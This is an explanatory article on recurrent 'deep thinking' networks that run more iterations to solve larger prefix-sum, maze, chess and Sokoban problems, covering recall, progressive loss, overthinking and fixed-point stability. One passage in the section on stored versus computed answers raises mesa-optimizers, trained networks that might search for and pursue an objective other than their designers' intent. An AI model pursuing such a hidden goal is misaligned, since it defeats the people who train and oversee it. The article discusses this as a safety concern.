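# Recurrent networks that solve harder problems by iterating longer

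## Networks that reuse the same layers

A deep thinking network is a neural network that repeatedly applies one block of layers to its own output. Every repetition uses the same weights, so the network can run for more repetitions after training without being changed. Since 2021, researchers, many of them at the University of Maryland, have used extra repetitions to solve problems much larger than any in the training data. *Deep Thinking Systems* (Schwarzschild, 2023) describes an extreme case in which a network trained on 9×9 mazes with 30 repetitions solved an 801×801 maze after 10,000 repetitions. The design has since spread to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Networks with a similar internal loop also play the puzzle game Sokoban.

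### Fixed and adjustable depth

An ordinary feed-forward network passes its input through a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights until the final output matches the labeled answers. The designer fixes the number of layers, called the network's depth, in advance. A network with 20 layers therefore applies the same 20 transformations to every input, whether easy or hard.

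A deep thinking network replaces the middle of this chain with a loop. Schwarzschild writes the whole network as

*f*(*x*; *m*) = *h*(*r*ᵐ(*p*(*x*)))

Here *p* turns the problem *x* into an internal array of numbers, *r* is the repeated block, and *h* turns the final array into an answer. The superscript means the block runs *m* times, so *r*²(*x*) is *r*(*r*(*x*)). Each run of the block is called an iteration. Every iteration uses the same weights, so *m* can change without retraining.

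Effective depth is the total number of layers applied, counting every repetition. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained prefix-sum networks with one layer in *p*, four in *r* and three in *h*. Ten iterations of *r* give an effective depth of 1 + 10 × 4 + 3 = 44 layers, and twenty give 84, though the network stores weights for only eight.

Once the number of iterations *m* is fixed, the loop adds no power, because copying the block *m* times and laying the copies end to end gives a feed-forward network that computes the same function. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Going in circles is the way forward*, call this unrolling. Sharing weights is in fact a restriction, since the unrolled network could use different weights in each copy. In return, the looped network is more compact and can adjust its depth to the difficulty of the input.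 One vision model the paper discusses stops iterating when its confidence passes a threshold, so it finishes quickly on many images and runs longer on hard ones. Looping only helps on tasks where repeating the same operation is useful, and much of the research on these networks amounts to finding out which tasks those are.

Depth also limits how far information can travel. The networks for prefix sums and mazes are convolutional, and each layer computes a position's new value from that position and its immediate neighbors. Each added layer therefore lets an output depend on inputs one step farther away. The part of the input that can influence a given output is called that output's receptive field. If the last digit of an answer depends on a digit 31 places to the left, a network with fewer than 31 of these layers can get it right only by luck, whatever its weights. In a 512-digit string,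 the first digit is 511 places from the last, and the eight-layer design above needs 127 iterations to cover that distance.

More iterations therefore widen the receptive field, which is necessary but does not account for the whole gain from iterating. Schwarzschild and colleagues compared their recurrent networks at 16 iterations with 68-layer feed-forward networks that have the same receptive field. The recurrent networks still did better on strings longer than those in training.

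The word "recurrent" usually describes a network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates an internal state after each symbol, so a string of 32 symbols gets 32 updates. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022), Bansal, Emam and colleagues object that this ties the amount of computation to the length of the input, regardless of its difficulty. This design also suits problems whose answers can be produced piece by piece, unlike a chess move. A deep thinking network takes in the whole problem at once and applies the same layers repeatedly, so its computation depends on the chosen number of iterations. Some networks combine both kinds of recurrence. The DRC, a Sokoban-playing network from *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019), carries a state from one move to the next and also runs several internal passes within each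 move.

### Four test problems

Research on these networks uses a few puzzles whose difficulty can be adjusted, or at least measured. The simplest is the prefix sum modulo two. The input is a string of zeros and ones, and each digit of the answer records whether the number of ones so far is odd (1) or even (0). For the input 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0, the running totals are 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, so the answer is 1 1 0 1 1 1 0 0. Each digit depends on every input bit up to its position, so flipping the first bit would flip all eight digits of the answer. Longer strings are harder. The standard training strings have 32 bits, and the test strings have up to 512.

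Mazes are the two-dimensional counterpart. The network receives an image of a maze with its two ends marked and must return an image of the same size, with ones along the path between them and zeros elsewhere. The example below shows a 5×5 maze, with # for walls and S and E for the ends, next to its target.

```
S . . # .      1 1 1 0 0
# # . # .      0 0 1 0 0
. . . . .      0 0 1 1 1
. # # # .      0 0 0 0 1
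. # E . .      0 0 1 1 1
```

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples*, generate their mazes so that exactly one path joins the two ends, which means a solver never has to compare routes. It can repeatedly wall up every open square that has only one open neighbor and is not an end, until nothing changes. In the maze above, four passes leave only the marked path. Each pass uses only local information, and a bigger maze mostly needs more passes of the same rule, so mazes suit a network that repeats the same block. Mazes with a larger area count as harder, but this measure is a little loose because the two ends are placed at random and a big maze can have a short path.

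In a chess puzzle, the input is a position from the middle of a game, and the answer marks the squares where the best move starts and ends. In one puzzle from the 2021 experiments, White must move the queen from f3 to f7. The positions come from Lichess, a free chess server that rates puzzles much as chess federations rate players. A puzzle's rating rises when someone fails to solve it and falls when someone succeeds, and it settles after enough attempts. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained on 600,000 puzzles rated below 1,385 and tested on 100,000 rated above that.

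The chessboard, however, has a fixed size. Seven layers are enough to connect opposite corners, so extra iterations don't bring in information from farther away. They can help only if harder puzzles need longer calculation. Human ratings are indirect evidence of that, since people may miss the right move because it looks unnatural. Schwarzschild and colleagues concede that the ratings may be a poor measure of computational complexity.

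The fixed board also makes it easier for a network to reuse what it learned in training. Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, trained small looping transformers on prefix sums, sudoku and chess. Networks that received the problem only once, at the start, scored 0% on prefix sums in every configuration, but some had partial success on sudoku and chess. Labovich's explanation is that the states in which a network can settle depend on the size of its internal array. What a network learned about settling with 32 positions is mostly useless with 512, whereas a chess network always has 64 squares. Success on harder chess puzzles is therefore weaker evidence that a method scales.

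In Sokoban, the player walks through a warehouse and pushes boxes onto target squares, but cannot pull them. A box pushed into a corner that is not a target can never leave, so the level is lost, although the player can keep walking until the time limit. Such mistakes can happen in the first few moves, and their consequences may appear only much later. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a 1997 proof that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which means that no known method solves all levels in a time that grows only polynomially with their size.

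The usual Sokoban levels measure 10×10 including the outer wall, with four boxes and four targets, so once again the board does not grow with difficulty. Harder levels roughly mean longer solutions, although Guez and colleagues built their medium and hard sets from levels that trained agents had failed to solve, rather than sorting by length. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that extra computation before the first move helps most on levels whose shortest solutions are long. Unlike in the other three problems, the network gets no labeled answers and learns only from rewards and penalties for its moves.

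### Testing beyond the training distribution

Researchers normally test a network on new examples of the same kind it trained on. A network trained on 32-bit strings, for example, is tested on other 32-bit strings. On such tests, reusing layers makes little difference for prefix sums and mazes. Schwarzschild and colleagues report that recurrent and feed-forward networks both reached over 99% accuracy on prefix sums and over 97% on mazes. The recurrent networks did better only on chess, with 92% accuracy compared with 84% for the feed-forward networks.

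Extrapolation, which some papers call logical extrapolation or upward generalization, means solving problems larger or harder than any in training. The training and test sets cannot overlap, and high scores on the ordinary test are little evidence that a network will extrapolate. Feed-forward networks of 44 layers averaged about 25% on 40-bit strings, only eight bits longer than the strings they had trained on. Their receptive field was wide enough, since the first and last of 40 bits are 39 places apart. Feed-forward and recurrent networks both did almost perfectly when trained directly on the harder sets, so the feed-forward networks could learn the longer task, but what they had learned from the short strings did not carry over to it.

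Running a recurrent network for more iterations can improve its accuracy without any new training examples. It does not always help, and past some point accuracy can fall, a failure known as overthinking.

### Stored answers and computed answers

Amortization means doing computation during training and storing the result in the weights, so the model needs little computation when it is used. The term comes from statistics, where *Deep Amortized Inference for Probabilistic Programs* (2016) defines amortized inference as using earlier solutions, or other advance computation, to solve later problems faster. Millidge, in *deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization*, contrasts it with direct optimization, which computes an answer when it is needed. A chess program that builds a tree of possible moves from the current position is optimizing directly, while a network that maps the position straight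 to a move has amortized the work. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) makes the same distinction between language models that answer immediately, relying on deliberation done during training, and those that reason at length for every query.

Computing the prefix sums of a bit string modulo 2 shows the difference between storing answers and following a procedure. A table of answers for all eight-bit strings has 256 rows and gives each answer in one step, but it doesn't cover nine-bit strings. A short procedure handles any length by keeping one digit that starts at 0, flipping it at every 1, and writing it down at every position, but a string twice as long takes twice as many steps.

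No network in these experiments stores a literal table. There are about 4.3 billion strings of 32 bits, and the dataset contains 10,000 of them, so a network that solves nearly all the rest must have learned something more compact. It may still have learned a mapping that works only for 32-bit strings. A learned procedure is also stored in the weights. Learning the step takes compute during training and repeating it takes compute during use, so stored mappings and procedures mix more than the table suggests. Millidge gives the Go program AlphaGo as a deliberate mixture, since it searches a tree of moves but uses learned estimates to guide the search.

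Many definitions require a planner to look ahead explicitly with a model of the world. Guez and colleagues asked what to call a network that imitates such a planner almost perfectly. They chose to judge by behavior, and one of their criteria was that a planner should do better with more time to think. This is easy to measure, but several mechanisms could satisfy it. The repeated block may have learned one step of a general procedure, or a process that works on problems somewhat larger than those in training and then fails. In Sokoban, the network might use the extra passes to compare alternative plans. That possibility matters for AI safety because a trained network that searches for ways to satisfy an objective of its own, called a mesa-optimizer, could pursue something other than what its designers trained it for. Millidge had found it reassuring that standard networks lack recurrence,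 which makes such search hard to implement, but that reassurance does not extend to recurrent networks.

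## Running longer than in training, and the failure called overthinking

In 2021, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 32-bit prefix sums, 9×9 mazes and easy chess puzzles. They then tested the networks with more iterations on harder problems, using 40-bit and 44-bit strings, 13×13 mazes and higher-rated chess puzzles. An answer counted as correct only if every bit or pixel was right.

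Without extra iterations, recurrent networks with 9, 10 and 11 iterations solved 25%, 31% and 35% of the 40-bit strings. Feed-forward networks of the same depth solved between 22% and 25%. When the recurrent networks ran for longer, they solved more than 90%.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also built much deeper feed-forward networks, with 132, 264 and 528 layers. All of them fitted the 32-bit training strings well, but the best scores were 53% on 40-bit strings and 27% on 44-bit strings, and the 528-layer networks scored lower on both. Adding layers therefore did not help as much as repeating the same ones. A recurrent network has to learn one operation that makes progress every time it runs, whereas a layer in a feed-forward network can learn a step that is useful only at its own position.

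The gains on mazes were smaller but still clear. Networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the 13×13 mazes, and five more iterations raised this to over 70%. Performance on chess improved only modestly.

Running extra iterations also means choosing which answer to use, since the network can produce one after every iteration. Schwarzschild and colleagues used the answer from the iteration with the highest confidence, having found that confidence was a good guide to correctness. For a maze, they averaged the network's confidence over all the pixels, so an output with most pixels close to 0 or 1 scored higher than one with many pixels near 0.5.

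A rule of this kind was useful because the networks did not always keep a correct answer. In one published example, the output matched the right path at iterations 7 and 8, but a few pixels flipped at iteration 9. On problems of the training size, the damage was slight, a few tenths of a percent. Schwarzschild and colleagues remarked that a person with extra time on a maze does not suddenly get it wrong after solving it, and they asked whether a network could be as stable.

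### When extra iterations make the answer worse

Bansal and colleagues, including most of the 2021 researchers, used the term overthinking for the loss of accuracy when a network runs for too long. They retrained the original design with more channels (numbers stored at each position) and with 30 iterations. Its accuracy peaked at 95% after 42 iterations on 48-bit strings and at 86% after 40 iterations on 13×13 mazes, then fell sharply in both cases. The networks also solved 24-bit strings, which are easier than the training problems, in fewer than 30 iterations, but their answers became wrong as they kept running.

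Overthinking limits how far a network can extrapolate, because larger problems need more iterations. A network that breaks down after 60 iterations cannot solve a problem that takes 200. Choosing the most confident iteration helps only if one of the iterations produces the right answer. Bansal and colleagues kept this rule for the original design, which still solved none of the 512-bit strings.

Ordinary training does little to prevent overthinking. It compares the network's output with the correct answer after exactly 30 iterations, so it does not directly constrain what the block does at iteration 31. The block could also learn behavior tied to a particular iteration, such as a step that works only on the fifth pass. And because the block receives its own output as input, an error that hardly matters after 30 passes can grow over hundreds of passes.

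### Recall

In the original design, *f*(*x*; *m*) = *h*(*r*ᵐ(*p*(*x*))), the problem *x* enters the network only once, through *p*. After that, the internal array must retain all the information about the problem that later iterations need. If the block overwrites or blurs any of it, no later iteration can recover it.

Recall gives the block a fresh copy of the problem at every iteration. Writing φ for the internal array, the update changes from

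φₖ = *r*(φₖ₋₁)

to

φₖ = *r*([φₖ₋₁, *x*])

The brackets mean that the network stacks the two arrays. In the prefix-sum networks, the internal array holds 400 numbers for each position in the string. Stacking the input bit with them makes 401, and an extra convolutional layer reduces these to 400. The rest of the block then runs as before.

Bansal and colleagues reject the explanation that the additional layer improves accuracy simply by making the network slightly larger, because making the original networks deeper or wider produced much smaller gains.

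### Progressive loss

The other change concerns training. A loss is a number that measures how far the network's output is from the correct answer, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. To do this, the training program computes gradients, which give the effect of a small change in each weight on the loss. Progressive loss rewards the network for improving a partly finished answer, whatever stage that answer has reached. With *m* as the maximum number of iterations, each training step goes as follows:

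1. Draw a random number *n* between 0 and *m* − 1, and a random number *k* between 1 and *m* − *n*.
2. Run the block for *n* iterations without recording the information needed for gradients.
3. Treat the resulting state as a new starting point, run *k* more iterations, and compare the output with the correct answer. The error is the progressive loss.
4. Separately, run all *m* iterations from the beginning and compute the ordinary loss.
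5. Combine the two as (1 − α) × ordinary loss + α × progressive loss, and adjust the weights to reduce the total.

Suppose *m* is 30, *n* is 12 and *k* is 7. The network first runs for 12 iterations. Training then adjusts the weights so that seven more iterations bring the answer closer to the correct one. Because the program recorded nothing during the first 12 iterations, the progressive loss cannot adjust the weights to produce a more convenient state at iteration 12, and the block has to work with the state it receives.

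Since *n* changes from one training step to the next, a behavior tied to iteration five is of little use. The starting states also contain whatever errors the network has made so far, so the block is trained to correct them.

The best value of α varied widely between problems. Bansal and colleagues used 0.01 for mazes, 0.5 for chess, and 1 for prefix sums, where the ordinary loss is removed. They found these values by trying a few settings for each problem and gave no rule for predicting the best one, so a new problem would need its own search.

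### What each change contributes

Bansal and colleagues trained networks with and without each change, using 32-bit strings, 9×9 mazes and the 600,000 easiest chess puzzles. They then tested them on 512-bit strings, 59×59 mazes and the next 100,000 puzzles in order of difficulty. The table gives the highest average accuracy reached at any number of iterations.

| Network | 512-bit strings | 59×59 mazes | Harder chess puzzles |
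|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 0% | 0% | 61.2% |
| Recurrent, with neither change | 0% | 0% | 78.8% |
| Progressive loss only | 11.3% | 0% | 82.3% |
| Recall only | 96.2% | 82.7% | 82.1% |
| Recall and progressive loss | 97.1% | 97.3% | 82.7% |

Recall accounts for nearly all the improvement on prefix sums. Adding progressive loss barely changed the peak accuracy, but the networks reached it after 237 iterations instead of 466. On mazes, recall was again essential, and progressive loss raised average accuracy from 83% to 97%. It also reduced the reported variation between maze networks from 15 percentage points to less than one.

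The random starting point in progressive loss may matter too. When Bansal and colleagues fixed *n* at 0, so that every run started from the beginning, recall networks solved 90% of the 512-bit strings, compared with 96% without progressive loss. But the scores of the *n* = 0 networks varied by about six points, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

On chess, the two changes together added about four points, and either one alone gave most of that gain. The table understates their value because it reports each network's accuracy at its best iteration. Networks that lacked either change lost much of their accuracy after about 70 iterations, while networks with both kept it. On still harder puzzles, even the best networks seemed to reach a limit, which Bansal and colleagues did not explain.

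The best networks solved 74 of 100 mazes measuring 201×201. Of the 26 failures, 20 had a single wrong pixel out of 166,464, and none had more than seven. Bansal and colleagues also show a solved 801×801 maze. They give its iteration count as 10,000 in one place and 20,000 in another, but their figure of 100,004 layers fits only 20,000. This single example shows that a network can run for that long and still finish correctly, but not how often this happens.

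These averages also leave out failed training runs. Bansal and colleagues excluded any network that did not reach 99% accuracy on its training problems, reasoning that it had not learned the task. They dropped one in five maze networks with recall and about half of all chess networks, but no prefix-sum networks with recall. The published accuracies therefore describe only successfully trained networks, and anyone repeating the experiment should expect to discard some runs.

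### How many iterations a larger problem needs

Each layer of width three extends the receptive field by one position in each direction, so the length of a string sets a minimum number of iterations. A recall network has one layer in *p*, five in the repeated block and three in *h*. The fifth layer in the block is the one that merges the problem with the internal array. After *k* iterations, an output can therefore depend on inputs up to

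1 + 5*k* + 3 = 4 + 5*k*

positions away. The same formula gives the total number of layers, and it matches the 10,004 layers that Bansal and colleagues report for 2,000 iterations.

Six iterations are enough to connect the two ends of a 32-bit string, and the networks were trained with 30, which reach 154 positions. For a 512-bit string, the condition 4 + 5*k* ≥ 511 gives *k* ≥ 101.4, so the last bit of the answer cannot depend on the first bit of the input until iteration 102. After 30 iterations, the last 357 digits of the correct answer each depend on at least one input bit outside the network's reach. A network trained for 30 iterations must run more than three times as long to have any real chance of solving the whole string.

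The networks with recall and progressive loss performed best at 237 iterations, a little over twice this minimum. Schwarzschild and colleagues had earlier plotted the output of a 2021 network after each iteration and found that the first bits settled early and the rest followed along the string. If the later networks did the same, they advanced by about two positions per iteration, although the layers allow five.

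Networks can fail even when they run for enough iterations to connect the two ends of a string. The 2021 networks had no recall layer, so their reach after *k* iterations was 4 + 4*k* positions. Nine iterations gave them a reach of 40, just enough for a 40-bit string, yet they failed on three quarters of those strings. Networks trained with progressive loss but without recall needed 127 iterations to connect the ends of a 512-bit string. Their accuracy on strings of that length peaked at iteration 171, when they solved only 11%.

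Schwarzschild and colleagues also widened the receptive field directly through dilation, which spaces out the positions each layer reads and needs no extra layers or weights. In 36-layer networks, dilation raised accuracy on 13×13 mazes from 23% to 51% for recurrent networks and from 18% to 27% for feed-forward ones. The narrower receptive field had evidently limited both kinds, but widening it helped the recurrent networks much more.

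For mazes, the distance between the two ends is a weaker measure of the work involved. A 59×59 maze is about 120 pixels wide, at about two pixels per square, and information would cross it in 24 iterations. The best networks reached their peak accuracy after 984 iterations, though the exact number means little because accuracy had long flat stretches. A path through a maze winds back and forth, and the network may be able to recognize a dead end only after ruling out the passages leading off it. It has to do this work in order, however wide its receptive field is.

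### Disturbing the network while it runs

Bansal and colleagues next interfered with the networks mid-run to see whether they would return to the right answer. The test used 13×13 mazes, which networks with recall, trained with progressive loss, normally solved after an average of 22 iterations.

One test added random noise to the internal array after the first iteration. Networks with both recall and progressive loss still solved every maze, in an average of 25 iterations. Another test replaced the whole array with zeros, and these networks again solved every maze, with almost no delay. Recall networks without progressive loss also recovered, but they needed about 12 more iterations in each test and solved 96% of the mazes after the array was erased. Networks without recall solved no mazes in either test.

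The researchers also ran a network on maze B for 50 iterations, then fed its internal array back into the block together with the picture of maze A. From that state, the recall networks with progressive loss reached the solution to A in every case, after about 29 iterations.

Networks without recall were certain to fail two of these tests. Setting their internal array to zeros erases all their information about the maze, and after a swap they have information only about maze B. Their scores of 0% follow from the design of the networks and don't show what they learned. The noise test is more informative, because an array with added noise still holds some information about the maze, and the networks could not use it. Every test is informative for networks with recall, because access to the problem does not by itself ensure that the block can recover from a bad state.

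Changing the problem during a run had similar effects. After a network had solved a 48-bit string, Bansal and colleagues flipped one bit and counted the iterations until the output was right again. Recovery took longest for bits near the start and became steadily shorter toward the end. This fits the task, since flipping the first bit changes all 48 digits of the answer, while flipping the last changes only one. When the researchers moved one end of a solved maze two steps closer to the other, recall networks corrected the path within a few iterations.

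The researchers also measured how much the internal array changed at each iteration. With recall, the changes kept shrinking, even when the input was random noise instead of a maze, whereas without recall they grew enormously. Recall networks therefore seem to approach a fixed point, a state that the block leaves unchanged. This would explain why they do not overthink, and why a user can choose a generous number of iterations in advance and use the final answer. Their recovery from another maze's state also suggests that the final answer hardly depends on the starting state.

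### Limiting how much the block can magnify differences

Recall encourages stability but doesn't guarantee it. In *Rethinking Deep Thinking*, Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare (2024) trained 30 small recall networks on prefix sums. For each layer in the repeated block, they measured the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the layer's weights can stretch an input. It was greater than one in most cases, so the internal array could grow with every iteration.

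Modest growth can go unnoticed in training. If an array grows by 5% per iteration, it is about four times its original size after 30 iterations, and the network may still work. After 200 iterations, it is about 17,000 times its original size. Its values can eventually exceed the largest number the computer can store, and the network then produces no usable output.

Bear and colleagues prevent this by limiting how much the block can magnify the difference between two states. For any two internal arrays φ and ψ, and the same problem *x*, they want

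‖*r*(φ, *x*) − *r*(ψ, *x*)‖ ≤ *K* ‖φ − ψ‖, with *K* less than 1.

The double bars denote the size of an array. *K* is called a Lipschitz constant, and a function with *K* below 1 is a contraction. Every iteration of a contraction brings any two states closer together. With *K* = 0.9, two states that start 100 units apart are at most 90 apart after one iteration, 81 after two and less than 0.003 after 100. Stefan Banach proved in 1922 that repeating a contraction leads to a single fixed point, whatever the starting state.

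The limit should not be too tight. In a convolutional network, information from the far end of a long string may need 100 iterations to arrive, and each iteration can weaken it by the factor *K*. With *K* = 0.5, the signal would shrink by a factor of at least 2¹⁰⁰ and become too weak to use. With *K* = 0.99, it could keep more than a third of its strength. Bear and colleagues therefore keep *K* just below 1.

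To build such a block, the training program divides the weights of each convolution by slightly more than their spectral norm, so that no layer can stretch its input. This limit is approximate because the program estimates the norms numerically. The problem *x* passes through a separate layer, and the network adds the result to the internal array. Since *x* is the same at every iteration, this addition shifts any two states equally and leaves the distance between them unchanged.

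The block's original shortcuts, which add the input of a group of layers to the group's output, also need changing. Even if the layers *B* shrink every difference between two inputs, the sum φ + *B*(φ) can enlarge it, because φ is added unscaled. Bear and colleagues replace the sum with a weighted average, (1 − γ)φ + γ*B*(φ), where γ is a learned value between 0 and 1. A weighted average of two functions that do not magnify differences does not magnify them either.

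The constraint made small networks much more reliable. Bear and colleagues trained 30 constrained networks and 30 ordinary recall networks on 32-bit strings, with progressive loss and 32 channels instead of the 400 that Bansal and colleagues had used. They then tested each network on 10,000 strings of 512 bits. Twenty-eight of the constrained networks exceeded 90% accuracy, compared with two of the recall networks.

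This does not contradict the 97% that Bansal and colleagues reported, since their networks were much wider. The number of weights in a convolution grows roughly with the square of the number of channels, so reducing 400 channels to 32 removes more than 99% of the weights in each layer. The constraint lets a small network reliably do a task that otherwise took a large one, and Bear and colleagues report reductions of up to three orders of magnitude in some cases. Widening an ordinary recall network makes it more likely to learn the task, but they found that it also causes large jumps in the loss during training, which ruined some runs.

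The constrained networks also use a different activation function (the simple nonlinear function applied after each layer), which may account for some of the improvement. When Bear and colleagues used this function in five ordinary recall networks, those networks also became more accurate on long strings and lost little accuracy over further iterations. The comparison of 28 networks with two therefore measures the effect of the whole redesign, not just the Lipschitz limit.

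Results on other problems were mixed. When trained on the 9×9 mazes that Bansal and colleagues had used, the constrained networks often learned trivial solutions that failed on larger mazes. Bear and colleagues instead trained on 17×17 mazes and tested on 33×33. On chess, the constraint made almost no difference, and the networks seemed to reach the same performance limit as before.

They also tried the traveling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest tour that visits every city once and returns to the start. The network trained on random problems with 15 cities and 45 iterations, without seeing any good tours. Its tours averaged 3.99 in length, compared with 7.5 for random tours and 2.85 for a simple method that always goes to the nearest unvisited city. With 30 cities and 120 iterations, the averages were 6.02, 15.0 and 3.50. The network had clearly learned something useful, but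 its tours were 40% longer than the simple method's with 15 cities and 72% longer with 30. A guarantee that the network will settle does not ensure that it settles on a good answer.

### Replications and failures on other problems

Later work has extended these methods to new problems, with uneven success. In a favorable case, *Learning to Stop Overthinking at Test Time* (2025) describes recurrent image classifiers trained on clean images and tested on images with 15 types of corruption, such as added noise. At a moderate noise level, a classifier reached 60% accuracy after 6 iterations. At a higher level, it needed 13 to reach the same accuracy. With 24 iterations, it did better than a feed-forward network of equal depth. The corrupted images were no larger than the clean ones, so extra iterations can help even when information doesn't have to travel farther across the image.

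In *Playing Hex and Counter Wargames using Reinforcement Learning and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Palma, Santos and Dias (2025) put a recall network with progressive loss inside AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself and uses a network to guide its search for moves. They trained the network on 5×5 maps and tested it on maps of up to 12×12, varying the number of iterations. Its win rate fell as the maps grew, and extra iterations made no apparent difference. A feed-forward network with 12 blocks of layers did better.

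Palma and colleagues offer two explanations. A strategy for a small war may not carry over to a large one as directly as a method for solving small mazes carries over to large ones. Or the networks may have had too little training, since they received 1,100 training steps and AlphaZero originally received 700,000. The second explanation seems more likely for this test because the maps were simple, with open plains, one unit and one location to capture. Receptive field was probably not the obstacle, since a 12×12 map is small for these networks and the best recurrent one used 30 iterations. Recall and progressive loss were not enough to make extra iterations useful in this test.

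The standard maze task may also be unusually favorable. *Continuous Thought Machines* (2025) points out that the output has the same shape as the input, so the network only has to decide whether each pixel belongs to the path. This suits a method that repeatedly updates every position from its neighbors. Even then, training often depends on a carefully chosen architecture or loss. The trivial solutions that Bear and colleagues got from 9×9 mazes support this, since their networks had recall, progressive loss and guaranteed convergence.

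Other researchers have tried to improve the training signal. In *DART*, Tran, Phung and colleagues (2026) observe that harder problems have vastly more wrong answers, while right ones remain rare. They add a little random noise to each correct answer in the training set, without changing which option scores highest at any position. A second network, the critic, learns to score these noisy answers higher than the solver's own outputs. The solver then learns both to match the correct answer and to raise the critic's score.

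Tran and colleagues report that this method made recall networks more accurate on mazes and chess, and kept their accuracy steadier across iterations. Softening the answers without a critic did not explain the gain. They propose adding the method to progressive loss, which they note does not fully prevent overthinking in compact networks.

### Stability without a correct answer

In *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) directly measured whether trained networks settle. They estimated how quickly two nearby internal states move together or apart as the block repeats. A network is settling if the states approach each other, drifting if they separate, and marginal if the distance between them barely changes.

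Their problems included Sudoku, where they made puzzles harder by removing more numbers from the 9×9 grid. They trained the networks with 16 iterations and an additional loss that penalized any change in the internal array during the final iteration. On puzzles with more missing numbers than any in training, accuracy rose from 19% at 16 iterations to 34% with more iterations. Without the additional loss, the internal array of the same architecture drifted instead of settling, and accuracy reached only 3%. Many of the hard puzzles have several valid solutions, and the researchers accepted any of them. Only about 6% of the answers matched the solution they had used to make the puzzle.

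Removing the repeated copy of the problem was even more damaging. The block learned to return its input unchanged, which made every state a fixed point and the network perfectly stable, but its iterations did nothing and accuracy fell to zero. In another version, the researchers removed the connections that pass information along the rows, columns and boxes of the Sudoku grid. This network settled more strongly than any other but also solved no puzzles. These results show that a network can avoid overthinking without solving any problems.

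The division between settling and marginal networks is less sharp than the labels suggest. Viakhirev and colleagues counted a network as settling when their measure was below −0.05 and as marginal when it was between −0.05 and 0.05. The 19 networks that solved harder puzzles of this kind had a median of −0.047, just inside the marginal range. None of the 19 was drifting, so there is stronger evidence that a network must not drift than that it must settle firmly.

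They also proved a condition under which further iterations cannot change the answer. The output layer divides the possible internal states into regions, one for each answer. If the total distance the state has yet to travel is smaller than its distance from the nearest boundary, it cannot cross into another region.

An answer that has stayed the same for many iterations can still change later. Suppose a state is 500 units from a boundary and moves one unit toward it at every iteration. The answer will stay the same for 500 iterations and then change. This can happen even if the steps keep shrinking. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on approach zero, but their sum grows without limit, so the state can still eventually cross any boundary.

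Bansal and colleagues showed that accuracy stayed level for hundreds of iterations and that the internal array moved less and less. Both observations fit a network that is approaching a fixed point, but neither proves that the answer would survive ten times as many iterations. A proof is possible if the network is a contraction, meaning that each movement is at most *K* times the one before, with *K* < 1. The total distance still to travel is then at most 1/(1 − *K*) times the next movement, or 100 times for *K* = 0.99. If this is less than the distance to the boundary, the answer will not change.

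Viakhirev and colleagues base their conclusions about extra iterations only on problems of a fixed size. In a separate test on graphs, networks that did well on the sizes they had trained on failed completely on larger ones, although they could handle longer paths in graphs of the same size. Handling a larger input is therefore a different ability from using more iterations, and long bit strings and large mazes require both.

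## Path independence: reaching the same answer from any starting state

When Bansal and colleagues replaced a maze network's internal array with one from a different maze, the network still found the right path. In *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) defined path independence, a general property behind such recoveries, and asked whether it explains why some networks gain from extra iterations. A network is path independent on a given problem if it reaches the same long-run behavior from any initial internal state.

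Two rules for updating a number show the difference between path dependence and path independence. Under *x* → *x* + 1, a start at 0 reaches 10 after ten steps and a start at 5 reaches 15. The gap never closes, so the rule is path dependent, and the result also depends on when the process stops. Under *x* → (*x* + 1)/2, the distance from 1 halves at every step. The first three steps give 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 from a start at 0, and 5, 3 and 2 from a start at 9. After 20 steps, both are within 0.00001 of 1. Extra steps do no harm, and a start far from 1 needs only a few more of them.

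A weather simulation resembles the first rule, since running it longer forecasts a later day rather than improving the forecast for the same day. Anil and colleagues proposed that, among networks that fit their training data, the path-independent ones make better use of extra iterations.

### Equilibrium models

Most of their experiments concern equilibrium models, which look for a fixed point instead of running for a set number of iterations. Writing *z* for the internal state and *x* for the problem, an equilibrium model looks for a state that satisfies

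*z* = *f*(*x*, *z*)

The simplest method is to apply *f* repeatedly until the state almost stops changing. Other methods, such as Broyden's method and Anderson acceleration, use several earlier states to estimate where *f*(*x*, *z*) − *z* is zero.

The method used to find a fixed point can affect whether it is found. Consider a block that acts on single numbers, *f*(*x*, *z*) = *wz* + *x*, where *w* is a learned weight. Its fixed point is *x*/(1 − *w*). With *w* = 0.5 and *x* = 1, applying the block repeatedly from *z* = 0 gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. With *w* = 2, the fixed point is −1, but each step doubles the distance from it, so repetition reaches −1 only if it starts there. A root-finding method such as Broyden's can still find it. Anil and colleagues observed that networks trained with Broyden's method struggled to find fixed points when run by plain repetition.

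Training can also skip the intermediate iterations. The effect of the weight on the fixed point *z*\* is

d*z*\*/d*w* = (1 − ∂*f*/∂*z*)⁻¹ × ∂*f*/∂*w*

In the example with *w* = 0.5, ∂*f*/∂*z* is 0.5 and ∂*f*/∂*w* is 2, so the result is 4. The formula uses only the final state, so the program doesn't need to store the earlier states. In a real network these terms are large matrices, and researchers often approximate the inverse because calculating it exactly takes a lot of computation.

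Path independence requires both weight sharing and recall. If every layer has its own weights, there is nothing to apply after the last layer, so the network has no long-run behavior. Without recall, the network receives the problem only through its starting state. A path-independent network's final answer doesn't depend on that state, so the network would eventually give the same answer to every problem.

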